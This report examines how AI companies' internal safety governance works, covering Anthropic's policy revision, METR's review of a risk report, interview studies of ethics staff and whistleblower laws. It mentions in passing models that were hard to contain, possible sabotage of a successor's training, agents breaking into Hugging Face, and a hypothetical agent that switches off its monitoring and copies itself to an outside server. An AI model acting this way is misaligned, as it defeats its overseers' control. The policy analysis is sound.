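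CNN's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, by Duffy and Eadicicco, reported the change during a separate dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, at the risk of losing government business, which makes it harder to dismiss the revision as simple greed. But the limits on military use concerned what a customer could do with Claude, while the promise to pause concerned whether Anthropic could keep up with its competitors.

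The revision affects safety staff in much the same way as Google's removal of its list of forbidden applications. A researcher who objects to a release can cite a rule less often, and usually has to persuade the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer instead.

### The resignations of Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026 in a letter to colleagues that he posted on X. His team studied how to prevent misuse of the company's models. He had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, on why chatbots flatter their users, and on one of the first safety cases for an AI model.

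Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where people faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He planned to return to Britain, write and perhaps study poetry.

In his letter, Sharma praised his colleagues and gave no example of a decision he opposed. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause two weeks later. Sharma may well have known about the plan, but he didn't mention it, so the letter doesn't show that the two events were connected. His complaint about pressure is credible because he had led a team and seen safety work from the inside, but it is too general to show whether any of Anthropic's protections had failed or whether he had tried to use them.

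Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, worked on model training and was not on the safety staff, so his departure shouldn't be counted as the loss of another safety researcher. People who train models can have well-informed concerns about safety, and they can use the reporting channel too. But his resignation is little evidence of how Anthropic treats the employees whose job is to check its models.

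Neither case resembles the dismissals at Google and OpenAI. Both men chose to leave, and there was no public dispute over confidential files.

### METR's review of the risk report

The revised policy relies heavily on Anthropic's own account of its risks, which makes outside review important. Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report covers highly capable models and its public version omits important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see material that the public doesn't, and they may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

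On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of one section of an Anthropic Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well.

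This reason is much less reassuring than the conclusion suggests, because it depends on the limits of Anthropic's models in July rather than on strong safeguards. The models keep getting more capable, so the conclusion may not hold for the next generation. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

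METR's access also let it see examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing those examples to a critic who could publish that judgement. But people who read only the public report would have formed too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

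The review could not delay a release, because the policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait for reviewers before approving one. It appeared about three months after the date that the risk assessment described. The policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. Anthropic says it may later require the review before approval, which would give the board and the Trust an independent opinion in time to use it.

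### Whether anyone has stopped a release

Anthropic has held back a model or added safeguards to one on a few occasions. In 2022 it finished training the first version of Claude but kept it private for months, partly for more safety testing and partly to avoid starting a race. The founders made this choice before the company had a Responsible Scaling Policy or a Trust.

The policy had its clearest effect in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. This required staff from many parts of the company to work on filters that block dangerous questions and answers, an effort Anthropic credits to the policy. The safeguards were ready at launch, so as far as outsiders know, the policy did not delay the release.

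Eight days before that launch, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply by dropping the requirement to protect the model against theft by sophisticated employees. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters. This may be correct, but the change shows how easily a company can meet its own requirement by rewriting it. Anthropic had also loosened a requirement in 2024, when its new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late under the old rule, and said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests.

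In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the general public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. This is the most visible case of Anthropic limiting a release for safety reasons. But the company said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision, which therefore suggests that its managers were cautious but doesn't show that the policy constrains them.

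No public document shows the officer refusing to approve a release, the Trust withholding its approval or an employee's report leading to a delay. Any of these may have happened without becoming public, because the board's quarterly updates on suspected breaches are private. Anthropic's record is as hard to assess as those of OpenAI's safety committee and Microsoft's sensitive-use reviews.

Anthropic could clear up some of this without revealing secrets. It could publish how many reports of breaches it receives and confirms each year, how often the officer has refused or postponed approval, and whether any release has needed the Trust's consent. The policy already requires an outside review about once a year of whether the company followed its procedures, and the review could include this information.

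On 24 November 2026, five days after the listing, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

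Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. A model can do damage inside a company, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. The decision to slow down or hold back stays with the company's leaders, as it does under the revised policy.

However, Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already described. If the employees are right about the strongest models, such an analysis should follow once Anthropic starts using them. The company decides when a model poses such risks, but the 200 or more employees who read the full Risk Reports would be able to tell if it had waited too long.

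## What interviews with ethics staff at many companies show

The disputes at Google and OpenAI became public because they ended in dismissals or resignations and involved people reporters wanted to hear from. Objections that employees raise and then drop don't make the news. To learn about these more ordinary cases, researchers have interviewed ethics staff and engineers at many companies, usually without naming them.

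Four of these studies are especially useful. The first section used two of them, by Rakova and colleagues and by Ali and colleagues, to explain why companies employ ethics staff. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed "ethics owners", their term for people responsible for ethics across a company. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, studied software engineers of any kind, not just ethics staff, who had ever had an ethical concern about their work.

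| Study | Interviews | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | Mostly team leaders with some responsibility for ethics, at technology companies with over 1,000 staff |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | People at 19 organisations whose work on responsible AI affected products |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Mostly current or former ethics staff, plus four people who worked on machine learning without a focus on ethics |
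| Widder and colleagues | 21 | Software engineers, drawn from 115 who answered a survey |

None of the samples is random, so these studies are better at showing how a problem arises than how common it is.

### Launches come first

Most of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed found their coworkers friendly and willing to help. Problems arose when following their advice would take time. Sam (interviewees' names are pseudonyms), who had worked at a large technology company, said that nobody was hostile, but teams felt they had to launch. Executives set launch dates with investors in mind, and product managers controlled the time and money. If a dataset needed new labels, the ethics staff often had to ask the product team to pay for them.

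Product teams also tended to consult ethics staff late, sometimes after training the model, when changes were most expensive. Gabriel, who had a background in philosophy, thought that much earlier contact would remove most of the anger. He wondered why teams waited so long, and one likely reason is that busy teams put off reviews they don't have to pass.

Ethics staff had no formal power, so they had to persuade people one at a time. Kate almost never said "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team, and told its members that she was there to help them make a better product. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, found out who had the most influence on a team before he presented his results. These tactics can work, but the results depend on who is involved, so one team may fix a fault that the next ignores. Several interviewees also said that the right answer was sometimes to leave AI out of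 a feature, and Kate's argument is of little use in those cases.

Some managers knew little or nothing about their company's ethics staff. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of an ethics team at their company. Siva, a director at another large technology company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because fairness issues "rarely surface". But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

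### How measured targets crowd out harms

Technology companies often steer their teams with a "North Star" metric, a single number such as monthly users or revenue, and smaller targets that feed into it. Promotions depend on these targets. Dave said that however much people want to do a good job, "quarterly goals will get in the way". Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics owners discussed this at nearly every meeting the researchers attended, because they wanted some measure of ethics to count in annual staff reviews.

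An invented quarterly review shows how the targets work. Tomasz manages a tool that hides suspected scam adverts on an online marketplace. Nadia, from the ethics team, suspects that it also hides honest adverts by people whose first language isn't English, and she asks for three weeks to check. The launch is due on 15 September and the quarter ends on 30 September. The company scores Tomasz out of 100:

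| Goal | Launch on time | Launch three weeks late |
|---|---|---|
| Launch by 15 September | 40 | 0 |
| 100,000 users by 30 September | 40 | 0 |
| Under 5% of honest adverts hidden in tests | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |

Nadia is right about the fault. In tests the tool hid 300 of 10,000 honest adverts, or 3%, so it met the target. But it hid 180 of the 9,000 by native speakers (2%) and 120 of the 1,000 by non-native speakers (12%). Nobody split the results this way, because no goal required it.

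The check would make sense even for a company that cared only about profit. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious fault that would cost $1 million in lost sellers over the next year, while the delay would cost $100,000. If the check reliably led to a repair, it would save the company $200,000 on average. Tomasz would still lose 80 points, and the saving would come after his review, perhaps in another department's accounts. The sellers' own losses would not appear in the company's accounts.

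Nobody in this example wants to hurt the sellers. But the scores reward what the company can count by the end of the quarter, while the harm is slow, scattered and mostly suffered by people outside the company.

Ethics staff often have to prove a harm before anyone will act on it. James, a doctoral student, was an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more by leaving its platform as it was than by slowing it down. He doesn't think he saw anyone find such evidence while he was there. The company could measure lost engagement precisely, so in practice it treated harms that nobody could measure as zero.

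Adding a target for the harm can help. A limit on the gap between native speakers and everyone else would have caught the fault in Tomasz's tool. But engineers who hear about fairness tests tend to ask what score they need, 80% or 85%, and often neither the law nor research provides an answer. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than a lack of metrics. A team with one fairness target may stop looking for other problems after meeting it.

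Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* that a preference for numbers also pushes aside what people know from experience. For example, a seller whose adverts keep disappearing might notice the fault before any analyst does. Widder proposes technical methods that make their limits clear.

Unlike a target, a required check would have to be done before Tomasz could launch. He would have to allow three weeks for it when he set the date, and he would lose no points for it.

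### Reorganisations and personal risk

Technology companies reorganise their teams often, and this hurts ethics staff more than most employees. An ethics employee whose influence depends on knowing the right people may have to rebuild those relationships, even if nobody has lost a job, whereas an engineer who controls a piece of software still controls it afterwards. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and couldn't find out what his predecessors had already tried.

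Staff who press a concern also take a personal risk. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer, left because he expected to one day find a serious problem close to a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several companies, said that the people most committed to the work often belonged to marginalised groups. If so, the risk falls mainly on employees who may already find it harder to be heard. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning, so one well-known case can affect people at other companies.

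Rakova and colleagues found that 11 of their 26 interviewees did ethics work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. A few described stress. Some had left their organisations within about a year of the interviews, though people in technology change jobs for many reasons.

Money and immigration status affect who can risk refusing work or resigning. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees explained that Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B work visas may have to leave the country if they lose a job and can't quickly find another. Engineers who had refused work or resigned often mentioned savings, parents who could help or a lack of dependents. One had received life insurance money after his father's death and no longer needed the salary.

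### Which concerns people feel able to raise

Widder and colleagues sorted engineers' concerns by how much of the business they called into question. Concerns about bugs were the easiest to raise. An engineer who reported a fault in safety software for construction cranes got an enthusiastic response, because recent accidents had made everyone nervous. An investigation traced the fault to a data entry error.

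Concerns about an intended feature met more resistance. One engineer had to round down map coordinates in software that decided whether a property qualified for insurance. The rounding would have wrongly excluded some owners, so he suggested a third answer, "check further", for properties near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

Some engineers objected to a whole product, such as a model for finding customers likely to take on more debt than they could afford. No change to the code would have resolved that objection. An engineer at a payday lender had doubts about the entire business but saw no point in raising them, because doing so would in effect have meant asking the founders to close the company.

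The difficulty therefore depends more on how much the company would have to give up than on how serious the harm is. This is consistent with Google's reaction to a paper that questioned large language models in general.

Engineers with some leverage occasionally won larger arguments. One on a hospital software project told his manager he would not rush out an update that endangered patients, even if it meant being fired, and management reconsidered. Another, worried about a system that identified people in photographs, persuaded his company to build one that only checked whether two pictures showed the same person. He argued that the team was too small for the harder task, which avoided the harm he feared but set no precedent for the next engineer with an ethical objection.

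These 21 were ordinary engineers, and only one worked for a very large technology company at the time. Ethics staff have more right to raise concerns, but their tools can limit which concerns they raise. *Power and Play*, by Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, cites earlier work suggesting that checklists and toolkits restrict criticism to the subjects they cover and make broader concerns seem illegitimate. For example, a checklist on biased data gives an employee an official way to report that problem, but not to ask whether the company should build the product.

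### What helps

Rakova and colleagues also asked what made the work easier. Some interviewees described internal review boards, a way to take problems to senior management, and publication rules that everyone followed. Others valued roles that covered several product groups, and performance reviews that gave credit for teaching colleagues or taking risks for the public good. These practices were still uncommon. In many organisations progress depended on individuals, such as one employee who took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues.

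Participants in the researchers' workshop recommended a veto at several levels and noticed that such reforms depend on each other. For example, an open meeting about the company's values achieves little if employees fear punishment for what they say there.

A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked under compulsory review much like Microsoft's, and they usually liked it. Their testimony is useful, but neither study compared the products of companies with and without such systems.

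*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) surveyed product managers who work with generative AI. Where leaders were committed to responsible AI, the odds that a manager took any given precaution were 1.94 to 4.42 times as high. If 20% of managers would otherwise take a precaution, 33% to 52% would take it under committed leaders. The survey can't show that leadership caused the whole difference, because conscientious managers may choose to work for such leaders.

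### What newer studies change

The four main studies are now several years old, and conditions have partly improved. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Early interviewees often tested for bias only after a scandal, or because one person insisted. Since 2023, researchers have found more dedicated roles, more routine testing and more careful documentation. Documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets, which shows that companies can reward at least part of the work, although documentation is easier to count than prevented harm.

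Companies' priorities have changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 studies, including recent ones, reported that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which would benefit from a report of progress, so their emphasis on this problem is more convincing.

Resistance comes from technical staff as well as executives. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers joined a company that wanted to improve its responsible AI templates, checklists and audits. They found that the more urgent problem was that technical staff were reluctant to engage with them at all. The finding comes from one company, where the researchers observed meetings and held only five formal interviews.

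IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a survey of 421 developers in which over half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Ethics staff may have more potential allies than they realise, though developers can regret a project and still finish it.

Researchers have much less evidence about safety staff at the companies that build the most capable models. Deng and colleagues note that most of the studies they reviewed concerned older kinds of AI, which make predictions or classify things, and they call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Staff there may face different problems because of the companies' pace and the stakes of the work. For instance, someone testing whether a model could help build a weapon may be much less free to describe her work to a researcher than someone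 testing a photo app.

*Call on AI Companies*, a post by the whistleblower support group AIWI, reports that many of the current and former employees the group interviewed did not know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A promise not to dismiss anyone would do little to calm that fear, because a manager can also punish an employee with a dull project or a smaller bonus, and the motive is hard to prove.

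AIWI has also developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It has promised a report but says it won't compare the companies, so the results may show what frightens staff across the industry, but not whether Anthropic's employees trust their reporting channel more than OpenAI's trust theirs.

### Who is missing from the interviews

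Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. These refusals could bias the results in either direction, since people with bad experiences may be especially keen to talk or especially afraid to. Outside groups can meet resistance too. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

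Researchers have to withhold many details to protect the people who agree to talk. Because the field is so small, *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) describes interviewees' employers, job titles, technologies and locations only in general terms. As a result, readers can't ask the employer for its side or check whether a complaint came from a team with a weak reporting line.

The largest gap in these interviews is the view of managers who rejected ethical advice. A manager might say that an ethics colleague raised a vague objection a week before launch, could not name an acceptable error rate and had no evidence that anyone would be hurt. Some of the ethics staff concede that they lack clear standards. Researchers could learn more by interviewing both sides of the same decision, although confidentiality would make this hard to arrange.

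The agreement between so many studies is also weaker evidence than it seems. If researchers find interviewees through the same conferences and friends, many studies can repeat the same bias. In Deng and colleagues' review of 161 papers, the interview studies had 27 participants on average. About 80% of all the papers included people in the United States, and only two included a controlled experiment.

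### The charge of ethics washing

Critics accuse companies of keeping ethics teams mainly to protect their reputations, and some insiders partly agree. An engineer told Metcalf and colleagues that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". Another interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. The ethics staff's lack of power also supports the criticism, since a company that wanted results would presumably let them do more than make requests.

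Metcalf and colleagues reply that there is no reason to doubt the good intentions of people inside these companies. This is a better defense of the employees than of the companies, because a company can hire sincere people for cynical reasons, and their sincerity makes its display of concern for ethics more convincing.

Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff do get some changes made, though inconsistently, so the teams are more than decoration. Some of their successes may also be missing from the public record, because companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch.

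A company that pays for ethics work because it fears bad press can still fix real faults, and its motive may not matter much if the work is good. But that fear gives it little reason to fix faults that journalists are unlikely to find, such as those in software sold to other businesses.

Deng and colleagues warn of a related problem, "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and documents that satisfy a rule but barely affect its products. They compare it with the period after the United States banned discrimination at work, when employers created formal procedures and courts treated these as evidence of good conduct even where little else had changed. This can happen without any intention to deceive, and executives may believe that the procedures work.

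A company's internal records could help show how far concern for its reputation explains which faults it repairs. Researchers could divide the faults an ethics team reported into those likely to reach the press and those outsiders would probably never discover. If the company repaired equally serious faults in both groups equally often, reputation would be a poor explanation of its behaviour. Someone outside the company would need to choose the cases, because a company worried about its image would be tempted to pick flattering ones.

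## Laws that protect staff who report risks

Whistleblower laws protect employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, usually by letting them sue an employer that punishes them for it. These laws have long been poorly suited to AI companies, because most of them cover only illegal acts and many of the risks that worry AI staff come from legal conduct. A California law written for this problem took effect in January 2026. The European Union has extended its general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of its AI Act, and the US Congress is considering a bill. None of the three clearly protects an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR.

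### Why ordinary whistleblower law misses many AI risks

Suppose a tester finds that a new model could help a novice make a nerve agent, and her managers decide to release it anyway. In most of the United States, no law forbids the release, so she has no offence to report. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke a law or regulation.

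The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but protections for private-sector workers generally cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. Congress wrote some of the best-known private-sector protections after financial scandals such as the collapse of the energy company Enron. OpenAI employees could therefore take a complaint about their contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2024, but no equivalent agency handled warnings about a dangerous model.

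Laws can protect staff who report dangers as well as those who report illegal acts. An alleged danger may depend on a forecast that experts dispute, but judges can decide the case without settling the forecast, by asking whether a reasonable person who knew what the employee knew would have believed in the danger. Government employees have had protection on roughly this basis for decades. Covering only illegal acts does have the advantage that a court can check an alleged offence against a statute.

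In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues stress how hard it is to prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. Even if she could prove retaliation, she might have had no claim under ordinary whistleblower law if the product was legal.

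### Whom and what California's SB 53 covers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) added a chapter on AI whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The special protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injuries caused by a model that has escaped control, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour should qualify, but a researcher who studies bias in hiring software probably does not, so the law protects safety teams much better than ethics teams. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger by chance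 may not qualify either.

The definition doesn't mention contractors. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Employees outside the definition can still use section 1102.5 to report violations of SB 53, but not to report a danger that breaks no law.

One of the two things a covered employee may disclose is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The risk must involve an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as a loss of property. An AI model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack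 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

This threshold is high. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents probably did far less than $1 billion of damage. The law would have protected an employee who foresaw it and warned the authorities only if they had good reason to think that such an escape could do much worse. The threshold also excludes serious harms that build up over many incidents, such as self-harm encouraged by a chatbot across many conversations, because the deaths or damage must come from a single incident.

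SB 53 also protects covered employees who report violations of its own rules for developers, and they don't have to show any danger. The rules forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They also require large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a large developer skipped a test that its framework required, a covered employee could report it even if the model turned out to be harmless.

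### Whom staff may tell, and what happens if the company retaliates

SB 53 protects disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she is protected even if she is wrong. Developers may not use a contract or company policy to prevent these disclosures, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could not lawfully stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general.

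The list of protected recipients omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives reports of critical safety incidents from companies and the public. An employee who told the office about a violation of the law could still rely on section 1102.5. If she reported a danger that broke no law, her claim to protection would be weaker.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that the company is creating such a danger or violating the law. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

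This makes some of Anthropic's earlier promises to its staff legally binding. The monthly update is a useful addition, because someone who hears nothing for six months may conclude that nobody read her report. But the company still investigates itself, and managers of a small team may guess from the technical details who wrote an anonymous report.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue under rules of proof that favour her. She first has to show that her protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company then has to prove, by the much stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. In court, it would therefore have to address whether it would have dismissed someone else for the same act, a question that the dismissals at Google and OpenAI left open.

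A court can also order temporary relief before the case ends if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The California Legislature told judges to consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal, but it does not prevent the company from disciplining the employee for unrelated conduct. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

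The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks certain rules, such as the duty to report incidents. This penalty doesn't cover retaliation, so a dismissed employee has to bring her own case.

### The EU directive and the AI Act

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and it has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and the office can ask follow-up questions through it without learning who the person is. Until August 2026, someone who used the tool to report only a breach of the AI Act could not count on the directive's protection against retaliation.

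The directive covers far more people than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants, former employees and trainees, whatever their duties. They need reasonable grounds to believe what they report is true. They can report inside the company or directly to a public authority, and companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel. If someone is treated badly after reporting, the employer has to prove it acted for other reasons.

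Protection still depends on a breach of law, but the AI Act makes a wider range of dangerous conduct illegal. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health and safety. The tester who worries about nerve agents could therefore argue in Paris that releasing the model without adequate safeguards broke the law, an argument she would not have in many American states.

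The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so the details vary. It probably offers little protection to an engineer in San Francisco employed by an American company under American law, even if the AI Office welcomes her report.

### The federal bill, New York and Illinois

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect staff who report a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the bill, staff could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back and receive twice the lost pay. The bill would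 also stop companies from making staff agree in advance to settle such disputes in private arbitration.

The bill has broad support outside Congress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a press release from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, lists 22 groups that support it and argues that confidentiality agreements deter AI staff from talking even to the government. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, when Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026.

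New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but AI company staff there can already rely on broader state laws that apply to every industry. New York's labour law protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is not illegal. Employees normally have to try to alert their employer before going to a public body. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states, but Illinois has had a similar rule since January 2025. A tester in New York or Chicago therefore has wider protection for reporting dangers that are not illegal than one in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

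### One danger and four people told about it

A hypothetical case shows how these laws differ. Hannah tests AI agents for a large developer. In 6 of 300 trials, a new agent switches off its monitoring and copies itself to an outside server. She has good reason to think that such an agent could shut down a regional power network and do billions of dollars of damage. The agent has not failed any test in the company's safety framework, and the company plans to release it in a week.

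On Monday Hannah tells her manager, and on Tuesday a regulator. On Wednesday she tells an evaluator at a nonprofit that is assessing the company's models, and on Thursday a journalist. The table shows which disclosures each law would protect if she worked where it applied:

| Person told | SB 53 | New York's labour law | EU directive | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an internal report of a breach | Yes |
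| Regulator | Yes, if the attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, normally after telling the employer | Yes, if she reports a breach | Yes, if the Justice Department |
| Evaluator | No | No | Only if the company has authorised the evaluator to receive reports | No |
| Journalist | No | No | Sometimes | No |

The directive protects public disclosures when authorities have failed to act on a report in time, usually within three months. It also protects such disclosures when the public is in imminent danger, or when an official report would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. Hannah could argue that the danger was imminent because the release was a week away. The company would answer that she had given the regulator only two days.

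Now suppose that Hannah works in California and the company dismisses her on Friday. She sues under SB 53 and shows that her protected reports to the manager and the attorney general contributed to the decision. The company answers that it would have dismissed her anyway for giving confidential results to the evaluator and the journalist, disclosures that were not protected. If it can show that it dismissed two other employees for similar leaks last year, it may win despite her protected reports.

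If Hannah had stopped on Tuesday, her legal position would have been much stronger, but the agent might still have been released on schedule. SB 53 sets no deadline for the attorney general to answer her and doesn't let the office block the release. The evaluator, however, might understand her results within an hour. Someone in Hannah's position therefore has good practical reasons to approach the evaluator, whom the law doesn't cover.

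### The dismissals at OpenAI and the question of the evaluator

The dismissals at OpenAI that became public in October 2026 made this gap a practical problem, because the dispute partly concerned what staff had told outside safety organisations. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer who doubted that any law covered such disclosures, explained why in a post that Nolan quotes. California protects staff who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Bullock added that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups.

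Tomek Korbak's position differed from Hannah's on Wednesday. OpenAI had invited METR in, and Korbak says talking to METR was his job. In their letter, he and his colleagues describe close communication with outsiders as essential to building trust during the investigation. He doesn't claim to have been a whistleblower. None of these laws deals with an employee whose job is to inform an evaluator and whose employer later decides he told it too much.

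The three researchers also say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. The company denies this allegation, which might matter more in court. If one of them had warned a manager about a catastrophic danger, and a court found that the warning contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it had an independent reason. If the company acted only because of what they told METR, SB 53 would probably not help them, even if they had followed every instruction. They would have to rely on another law or a promise in their contracts.

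Evaluators who enter a company by invitation can't easily defend the staff who help them, because they have to consider whether the company will invite them back. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, according to NPR, though it may have had several reasons.

Legal protection for staff who report dangers to outside evaluators will matter to more people as companies admit more of these evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. It also describes three new federal proposals that would affect these staff differently. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Telling one of them about a catastrophic danger could then count as telling a federal authority, which SB 53 already protects. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER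 Act would rely on independent organisations instead, so the gap in protection would remain unless Congress named those organisations as protected recipients.

### Confidentiality and named recipients

Companies have strong reasons to keep some of this information secret. A description of how an agent escaped may show criminals how to repeat it, and a plan of the company's computing systems could help a foreign government steal a model. An employee who knows only one part of the business may not recognise which details are dangerous. A nonprofit evaluator may have weaker security than the company and may also work for its competitors. A court cannot make information secret again after a journalist has published it.

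These arguments are weaker against disclosure to a few named recipients who have a duty to protect what they learn than against a general right to tell anyone. SB 53 already works this way. It exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires the attorney general to give strong consideration to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report to other authorities.

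Legislators could extend this approach to disclosures to evaluators. They might protect a covered employee who gives safety information to an evaluator if her company has already given the evaluator access, the evaluator has signed a confidentiality agreement, and the information bears on the assessment. The protection could exclude passwords, code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A company could still dismiss someone who sent an evaluator its data centre plans.

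The best objection is that companies might respond by admitting fewer evaluators or choosing docile ones. That risk is serious while evaluation is voluntary, but it would shrink if the law required evaluation and a public body approved the evaluators. Another objection is that a nonprofit answers to its board and donors, whereas an attorney general answers to voters and courts. A more cautious reform would protect only answers to an evaluator's questions, which would cover work like Korbak's but not an employee who approached an evaluator unprompted.

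### Known uses of these laws

As of early December 2026, no public court case appears to have tested SB 53's whistleblower provisions, and no employee is publicly known to have won protection for reporting a breach of the AI Act. This is weak evidence that staff have stayed silent, because reports to the attorney general and the AI Office are confidential, the EU protection was only four months old, and a company may settle a dispute before anyone files a lawsuit.

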